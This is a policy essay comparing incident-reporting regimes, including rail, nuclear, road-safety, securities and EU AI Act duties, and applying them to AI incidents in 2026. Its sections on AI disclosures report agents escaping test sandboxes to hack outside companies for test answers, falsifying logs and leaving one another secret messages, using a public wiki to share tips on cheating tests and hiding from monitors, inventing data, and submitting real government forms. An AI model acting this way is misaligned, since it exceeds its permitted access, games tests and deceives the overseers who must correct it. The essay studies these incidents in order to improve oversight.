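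The railways are the best place to look for measurable effects. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American rail regulator, began a trial of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. It involved sites at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Workers sent reports to a neutral federal body, at first the Transportation Department's statistics bureau and later NASA, which removed the names. A local team of union members, managers and FRA staff then looked for causes and recommended repairs or changes in procedure. The railroad and the FRA agreed not to punish workers for events the agreement covered.

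Because the reports led to action at a particular site, evaluators could check whether accidents there changed. The FRA's summary of midterm results from one site reported a 31% increase in the number of rail cars moved between incidents and a 90% fall in disciplinary cases. The increase means that incidents per car moved fell by about 24% (1/1.31 ≈ 0.76), which would be a substantial gain for a scheme that consists mostly of forms and meetings. The fall in disciplinary cases is harder to interpret as a safety improvement, because the scheme itself stops managers from disciplining workers for many of the mistakes they report.

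A change over time at one site has other possible explanations. The recession of 2008 and 2009 cut rail traffic, which left yards less crowded, and railroads tend to lay off their newest workers first. Both could reduce accidents per car moved. Evaluators can account for this by comparing the site with similar yards outside the scheme, which the recession also hit. This comparison also helps them avoid mistaking a return to normal after an unusually bad year for an improvement.

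Comparing participating yards with others does not remove selection bias, because management, the unions and the FRA all had to sign an agreement before a site could start. A yard where they can agree probably has better relations than most, and might have improved anyway. A regulator therefore cannot use the results to predict what would happen at a yard where workers expect managers to try to identify whoever filed a report. The results also do not separate the effect of the reports from that of the joint team, which might have found many of the same problems by walking round the yard.

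The large freight railroads are the obvious example of companies that stayed out. None of them was taking part in C3RS when a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. The next month, they promised to join, but then argued with unions over whether they could still discipline some of the workers who reported. Norfolk Southern started a trial with about 1,000 workers in 2024, and BNSF followed with about 650 dispatchers. A regulator with twenty willing yards could learn more by choosing ten at random to start first. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect only on willing yards, but it would remove most of the doubt about whether the effect is real.

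### The case for combining them

Several proposals for AI recommend both mandatory and voluntary reporting. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a third channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. One authority would set minimum requirements for other agencies to adapt, and an independent board would investigate the worst incidents. The California frontier policy report also favoured combining the two. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine industries, suggest several systems for different groups, because the people who know about an incident are often scattered.

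In health care, Dixon and Frase found that reliance on voluntary reports led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the American government moved from voluntary standards towards compulsory reporting in selected fields. Both examples are reasons to add a duty to report to a voluntary scheme, but neither shows that a voluntary scheme adds much once a duty exists. Dixon and Frase's transport example is mainly about the value of boards that investigate root causes, which is a separate reform.

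The better evidence for adding a voluntary channel comes from the accidents that preceded the ASRS and INPO. Before the TWA crash, one airline knew about a near miss, but its competitors did not. Before Three Mile Island, a report to the regulator was not enough to spread the lesson. These cases show that a duty to report serious events had left a gap, but not how many later accidents the new channels prevented, because other things changed too. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry an alarm that warns crews when they are too close to the ground.

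Extra reporting channels for outsiders are most useful where outsiders see the harm. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which health workers' reports identified new incidents most often, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped. Pesticides are an extreme case because farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories may each see part of the harm. The American reporting network includes all of these groups, as well as several federal agencies and most states.

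Public reporting of AI incidents already exists, but it is limited. According to Dixon and Frase, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and a nonprofit maintain, held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023. It relies on submissions of media coverage, so it mostly organises what is already public. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had over 1,100 entries but sorted them by a different scheme, which made the two hard to compare. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the detail engineers need, and contrast them with an American database of dam failures that draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and the engineers who look after dams.

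The case for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting is strongest when each has a separate purpose, and mandatory reporting covers the events that the public needs counted or that demand an immediate response. If firms could meet the mandatory requirement by sending a confidential report to a body that does not punish, the combination would be weaker than mandatory reporting alone. The ASRS avoids this problem by excluding accidents, and the nuclear industry avoids it by requiring companies to report to the NRC regardless of what they tell INPO.

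### What AI firms disclosed in 2026

California officials held that the state's reporting requirement did not cover even the break-in at Hugging Face, so the public in the United States depended on what AI companies chose to disclose. The months after July 2026 are therefore a test of voluntary disclosure.

On 21 July, OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic started searching records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a test environment belonging to Irregular,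 an outside testing company, had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same kind of test, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. OpenAI learned of this break-in within eight days of describing another, apparently because a competitor had read its account and looked for similar incidents. Warnings are meant to prompt such checks, and this happened without a law.

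The same post covered a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. It had deliberately given models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. It found 19 events that went beyond what it had authorised, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

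Later disclosures owed more to outsiders. Meta acknowledged on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked another organisation's systems, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The letter describes the press coverage it cites as "subsequent", but Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* says the technology publication The Information reported the breach before Meta's statement. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report, which Google then confirmed, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). The confirmation came in September, nearly two months after Anthropic had described its own break-ins in Irregular's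 tests.

| Incident | First public account | Company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model breaks into a website in Irregular's test | OpenAI, 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta model attacks another organisation | The Information, by one account | 5 August |
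| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Reuters and independent researchers, 4 September | 5 September |
| Six further cases of OpenAI models misbehaving | OpenAI, 16 September | 16 September |
| Gemini models break into three companies | The Wall Street Journal, mid-September | Mid-September |

The German case is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms will disclose enough unprompted. For about two months, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned wiki for programmers, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors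 with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had departed from what people intended, while the Hugging Face break-in had followed the usual procedure for security incidents. This may be an honest account of how the company was organised,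 but it also meant that whether the public heard about an incident depended on how the company classified it internally.

The accounts that the companies published were often informative. Anthropic described how one model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, while a newer one stopped. It also admitted that neither it nor Irregular had properly checked the connection or watched the tests as they ran. A form listing only date, harm and cause might have left all of this out. But a company also chooses how to frame its account. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. An analyst at NASA can test such an explanation by telephoning the person who filed the report, whereas readers of a company's website have to accept or reject it as published.

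OpenAI responded to criticism over the wiki by publishing a disclosure procedure and six new reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. In one incident, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board, much as agents had used the wiki. Most of these events had no obvious victim. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, nearly a year before OpenAI published the reports.

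Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details of any case. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. That is a weak safeguard if disclosure stopped at senior leadership, as Reuters reported in the case of the wiki. The deadlines also apply only if the company decides that a case belongs on one of the faster tracks.

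None of this resembles the ASRS, which would be difficult to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an account of agents colonising a wiki would point to a short list of companies even without names. INPO is a closer fit because its members are few, know one another and suffer from one another's accidents. The exchange between Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI in late July was an improvised version of what INPO does routinely, but without regular inspections or the backing of a regulator with the NRC's powers.

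The mandatory channel may have worked better than the voluntary one in the wiki case. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published, the Commission got an account under European law that the public did not get. If it arrived afterwards, the reporting requirement added little to what journalists had already found. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

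## Defining what must be reported, and how fast

A duty to report covers only the events that fit its trigger. If the infusion-pump maker must report "any overdose that injures a patient", it can lawfully stay silent about a doubled dose that a nurse stops in time. A broader trigger, such as "any fault that could affect a dose", would require it to report even sticky buttons. Whoever drafts the trigger must also decide who applies it, when the time limit for reporting begins and how much the firm must report initially.

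### The choices in a trigger

Actual harm is easier to define than possible harm. A death or hospital admission leaves records outside the firm, so an authority can check whether the firm reported it. But a rule that requires reports only after harm leaves out near misses, and it produces reports mainly about events the authority would have heard of anyway. Requiring reports of possible harm gives earlier warning, but the rule needs a threshold because almost any fault could hurt somebody in some circumstances. One workable threshold is the failure of a named safeguard. For example, the maker of a drug pump might have to report every dose above the programmed limit, whether or not a nurse caught it.

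A reporting rule can list the events that firms must report or set a general standard such as "material" or "serious". A list is quick to apply and easy to enforce, but it misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. A standard can cover unforeseen events, but the firm nearly always decides whether an event meets it, and the firm has an interest in the answer as well as the facts. An authority can limit this discretion by keeping the power to demand a report on any event it hears about from someone else.

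The reporting deadline can run from when the event happens, when the firm hears an allegation, when it has reason to believe the allegation, or when it concludes that the event qualifies. The later the starting point, the more the firm controls its own deadline. A 72-hour limit that starts after a three-month inquiry allows a much later report than a 15-day limit that starts at the first complaint.

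A firm that must send a complete account will also want to finish investigating first. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the Australian Medicare system's statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. If it had been required to send a few lines at once and the analysis later, it would have had no reason to wait.

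### Three working models

American nuclear operators work from a list of events they must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by telephone within hours and in writing within 60 days. Many of these events hurt nobody. Operators have one hour to report that they have declared an emergency. They have four hours to report that a running reactor's protection system has shut it down, or any event for which they plan a press release about public health or safety. The events they must report within eight hours include conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, such as a fault that would have disabled a plant's emergency cooling, even if the cooling was never needed.

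The written report analyzes the event, covering the cause of each failure, the consequences for safety, the corrective action and any similar events at the same plant. Operators had 30 days to submit it until 2001, when the NRC extended the deadline to 60 days. They can withdraw a telephone notification if later analysis shows that the event did not have to be reported, so they have less reason to delay calling when in doubt.

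The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, uses a narrower list for cars that drive themselves or assist the driver. Its 2021 order covers crashes on public roads that had a listed result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag going off, if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this window, a company could leave out every crash in which the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a press report, even if the notice is only an allegation.

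Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report. It also dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only listed result was that a car needed towing, and set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for the minor driverless-car crashes that companies report monthly.

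NHTSA's list leaves little room for dispute about what to report, but some firms learn of more of their crashes than others. In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while many other makers hear of a crash only if somebody complains, so the count partly reflected how much each company knew about its crashes. A report can also be on time but misleading. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision promptly but left the dragging out of its first reports.

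The 2023 rule on cyber incidents from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, relies on companies' judgement. A listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

Some companies that could have used this freedom to stay quiet instead filed before deciding whether an incident was material. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a break-in by Russian state hackers and said it did not yet know whether the incident would affect its finances. That May, the head of the responsible SEC division asked companies to file such notices under a different heading so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

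| | Nuclear plants (NRC) | Automated driving (NHTSA) | Cyber incidents (SEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | List, including failures that hurt nobody | List of crash results | "Material" to investors |
| Clock starts | Event, or its discovery | Notice from any source | Company's own decision |
| First report | 1, 4 or 8 hours | 5 days (1 day before June 2025) | 4 business days |
| Fuller account | 60 days | Ten-day update in the original order | Amended filing when missing facts emerge |

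The SEC's standard suits investors but would be a poor model for safety reporting. Materiality depends on the size of the company, so an incident that ruins a small victim may be immaterial to the shareholders of the large firm that caused it. The nuclear list comes closest to what a safety authority needs, but it rests on decades of agreement about which systems keep a reactor safe. AI developers have no such agreement about which safeguards matter most, so a list for AI would need frequent revision. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to make those revisions, partly so that it can drop types of event once engineers understand them.

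### The definition in the three state laws

In California, New York and Illinois, the term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
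- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the risk must also arise from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. They give New York's threshold as 100 people, whereas Arnold and Llerena treat the three states' definitions of a critical safety incident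 as identical.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. This leaves the largest reporting gap for stolen models. In July 2025, while California's bill was before the legislature, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report. Under the law as enacted, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to the state unless the theft led to death or injury.

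California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The California form has four items, according to the statute's text as CounselStack reproduces it: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. California therefore allows 15 days for a report an engineer could write in an afternoon, and does not require the analysis that would justify the wait. The shorter deadline in the other two states makes the report more useful as a warning, but they do not require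 a second report either, so their authorities may also never receive that analysis.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified

The first hard case for the definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

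Nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so Arnold and Llerena set aside the three categories that require harm. They then broke the remaining category, deception, into its elements.

*Deceptive techniques against the developer.* When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The limited outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research provided more evidence in late August. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsified logs are hard to call anything but deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could still dispute whether the agents meant to subvert its monitoring or only to pass the test.

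California's AI law excludes behaviour that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that this expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They argued that the test was meant to bring out hacking skill in a controlled setting and that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to bring out deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. The broader reading would let a developer exempt most misbehaviour before release by pointing out that it was running a test at the time.

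Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to satisfy was a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct resembled two of the routes to catastrophe that the laws name, a cyberattack without human oversight and escape from the developer's control. But the definition also requires a link to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of both. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and the laws do not specify how large an increase is "material".

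California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. METR had not yet published its evidence about the logs. A spokesperson later defended the narrow rule to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That defence is less convincing for an incident in which a developer's own models attacked an outside company than for a minor one such as a stolen laptop. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

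### Amendments written around the last incident

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would cover attempts as well as successful break-ins.

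In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued that the extra staff and monitoring would cost smaller developers relatively more and protect OpenAI from competition, though he allowed that the safeguards might still be necessary. His objection applies mainly to the monitoring, because filling in a four-item form costs very little. A state could widen the reporting trigger without adopting the rest of OpenAI's request.

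The governor's own request was broader. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those large developers had recently reported. The resulting recommendations came in November, after what the governor called dozens of recent escapes from test environments, and are not yet law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends covering near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

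Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers would have had to report such events even if nobody had been hurt, but there would still have been room to argue about how much the risk had increased.

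A drafter can test any proposed wording against past incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a useful case. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

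The table below adds a hypothetical theft and the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The last column shows whether each case would meet a simpler trigger, under which a developer reports whenever its model acts on an outsider's system without approval.

| Event | State laws now | OpenAI's wording | Any unapproved action on an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed; California's office says no | Yes | Yes |
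| Agents exchange messages on a German wiki | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |
| Model files visa applications on a live site | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Thief copies model weights, nobody hurt | No | No | No |

OpenAI's wording fits the Hugging Face case well but probably doesn't cover the wiki or the visa forms, because those involved sites already open to the public. The simpler trigger covers both, and a developer could apply it without deciding what the model intended. It doesn't cover the theft, which needs its own entry on the list.

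Federal rules may overtake the states' efforts. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put the official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process. Fischer and Presta found no federal statute that clearly requires such reports. California's law already lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own if that standard is at least roughly as strict.

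### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents, and only the one for general-purpose models is fully in effect. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

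The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A provider that has signed it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. A final report should follow within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An early warning can still limit a spreading power failure, which may justify a shorter deadline for that than for a death.

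The other duty, in Article 73, concerns high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must notify national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). They generally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This period starts when the provider knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it, or probably did. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act allows providers to submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, this duty will have little to apply to before December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside other products.

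Both duties depend on a definition that, like the American one, mostly covers events that have already caused harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The thresholds are far lower than California's, since one death or one badly damaged building may be enough. The firm also notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

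Commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met this definition. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not, since it caused none of the listed harms, and they note that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches, is not binding. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

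OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so the dispute mattered less than it did in California. The office could also request more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office found the two companies' voluntary documents about their summer break-ins insufficient and sent them questions. The power to request information partly makes up for a vague reporting trigger, but only for incidents the authority has already heard of.

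### When the authority gets too much

Replacing a narrow reporting trigger with a wider one and a large fine for omissions can make the reports less useful. Banks, for example, must report transactions that they suspect involve money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models the effect of a very large fine for failing to report one. In the model, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they hardly suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. In the extreme case, a bank reports everything, which gives the government no more information than if it had reported nothing.

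Suppose a report costs a bank $1 to file, and the authorities discover one in ten laundering transactions that the bank fails to report. The bank will report a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it (the chance that it is laundering, times 0.1, times the fine) exceeds $1. A $100 fine leads the bank to report any transaction with more than a 10% chance of being laundering, and a $10,000 fine lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

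Suppose the bank has 10,000 transactions. Twenty have a 50% chance of being laundering, 180 have a 5% chance, and 9,800 have a 0.2% chance. Under the smaller fine, the bank reports only the first 20, and about ten are real cases. Under the larger fine, it reports all 10,000, and about 39 are real. If the authority has the staff to investigate only 20 reports and can't tell which are more likely to be real, it finds about ten cases under the smaller fine but has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding even one under the larger fine.

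The American figures are consistent with the model. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997, 204,000 in 2001 and 523,000 in 2005. Fines rose sharply after 2001, and Takáts found that prosecutions for money laundering did not keep pace with the reports. This is weaker evidence than the model, because launderers may have moved their money elsewhere to avoid the banks' scrutiny, and investigators had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

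Takáts proposed lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 99 on top of the filing cost would restore the 10% threshold even with a fine of 10,000. Charging AI developers to report incidents would be perverse while the main problem is unreported incidents, but overreporting is a real danger. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. A duty to report every instance of deception would overwhelm a small state office with reports of such cheating.

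Sorting incidents into tiers with different deadlines deals with this better than a fee would. NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes within days and minor ones in monthly batches. An AI authority could similarly require prompt notice when a model acts on a third party's system, and a periodic count, with a few worked examples, of cheating that stayed within the test environment. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate them. The company still decides which tier an incident belongs in, so the rule separating the tiers needs to be as factual as the rule for what must be reported.

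### Signs of a bad trigger

An authority that receives no reports may be overseeing a safe industry or may have defined reportable incidents badly. It can find out which by checking for incidents known from other sources. By late November 2026, after nearly 11 months of California's law and a summer of publicised break-ins, Fischer and Presta judged that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California assembly's privacy committee, had told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The emergency office must publish annual summaries from January 2027, and the first should help to show how many reports the law has produced.

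Reports that only repeat the news are another warning sign. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI told the public about its own part in it on 21 July. If the incident had qualified for reporting in California, and OpenAI had discovered its part on the day it told the public, the report would have been due by 5 August. An authority can measure this problem by recording whether each report arrived before or after the first public account. If most arrive afterwards, it should shorten the deadline or move the trigger to a stage before the harm is publicly visible.

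The most telling sign of a poorly defined reporting trigger is that it depends on a question nobody can settle without the facts a report would contain. One such question was whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, but OpenAI had no clear duty to report it until somebody had settled that question. NHTSA avoids this problem by asking whether the airbag went off and whether the software was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. An AI developer can usually establish within hours of detecting an incident whether its model reached someone else's computer and whether it had permission.

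## Setting penalties and leniency so that reporting pays

A pump maker whose defect plainly meets the trigger still has to decide whether to report it. In the earlier example, hiding a known defect cost 10 on average, with a 0.1 chance of discovery. A lawmaker can change the decision by raising the cost of hiding a defect or lowering the cost of reporting it.

### What each instrument does to a firm that knows

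A fine for failing to report raises the expected cost of silence only in proportion to the chance of discovery, so if that chance is 10%, a fine of 50 adds just 5. Fines that grow with each day of delay give a firm a strong reason to report on the first day, but they can discourage late reports. A firm that missed the deadline two years ago owes the whole accumulated sum as soon as it comes forward, so it may do better to stay silent and hope it isn't discovered.

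Fines for false reports target firms that meet the deadline but leave out the worst facts. They are easier to enforce than fines for silence, because the authority can compare the firm's statement with what happened. But they can make a firm write as little as possible while it is still unsure of the facts, so the rule should let firms correct honest mistakes without penalty.

Leniency reduces the penalty for a violation that a firm reports itself. In theory, that penalty should be no higher than the average penalty for staying silent. Immunity removes it entirely. If the firm can also keep what it saved by breaking the rule, it can break rules on purpose and then confess. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical factory that expects an inspection every December. The factory switches off its smokestack scrubber each January, pretends to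 discover the fault in November, and keeps the savings.

A bar on using a report in court leaves the penalty in place, but the authority must prove its case from other evidence. This helps a firm a lot if its report would be the main evidence against it, but little after a crash that leaves wreckage and witnesses. A narrow bar, like the one that protects American pilots, covers only the report itself. A wide bar covers everything the firm wrote while investigating, and may keep those documents from injured people as well as from regulators.

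The value of any of these protections depends on who must honour it. If a regulator waives its fine of 30 but customers can still sue for 70, the pump maker avoids only 30% of what it could owe.

### An amnesty for overdue chemical studies

American law requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. By 1991 the agency had found that some companies were not reporting tumours found in animal studies because they had weighed them against other evidence and decided that the risk was not substantial. EPA's position was that companies should consider such findings for immediate reporting without first weighing them against other evidence.

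Companies said that the penalties for late reports discouraged them from going back through their files. The law then allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a study that was a year late could in theory cost more than $9 million. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that signed up by 2 May 1991 and searched its files would instead pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total.

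A company that sent in 167 overdue animal studies reached the cap and could send in more without paying anything further. The agreement also discouraged companies from holding back doubtful studies, because EPA could still impose ordinary penalties if it later decided that an omitted study was reportable. Companies had to accept that each study they sent was a violation and give up their right to a hearing. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join. When it revised the terms in April, EPA (1991) allowed extensions for companies with many records to review, but said it would look unfavourably on requests from any that had sent nothing by 29 November.

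More than 100 companies took part and sent in over 10,000 studies. For comparison, the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* counts over 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977. The submissions showed that companies had known a great deal they had not reported, but not every study necessarily revealed a hidden danger, because the terms rewarded companies for sending anything that might conceivably qualify.

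The amnesty suited the backlog of studies already in company files, but it gave companies no reason to run new ones. It would also be hard to repeat often, because a company that expects another amnesty can delay reporting until it comes. EPA described the offer as a one-time programme.

### The terms of the Audit Policy

In 1995 EPA adopted a permanent form of leniency, known as the Audit Policy, that covers violations of federal environmental law generally. It splits a penalty into two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rule. EPA waives all of the gravity part if the firm meets nine conditions:

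- it found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system;
- no legally required monitoring, sampling or audit turned the violation up;
- it told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery;
- it did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, unaided or from a tip;
- it corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days;
- it acted to prevent a recurrence;
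- the same site had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the firm had no pattern of them across its sites in the past five;
- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement;
- it cooperated with the agency.

A firm that meets all but the first condition gets a 75% reduction. In either case, EPA can still collect the economic benefit of switching off the scrubber, so that the firm doesn't profit from it. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the conditions and act in good faith.

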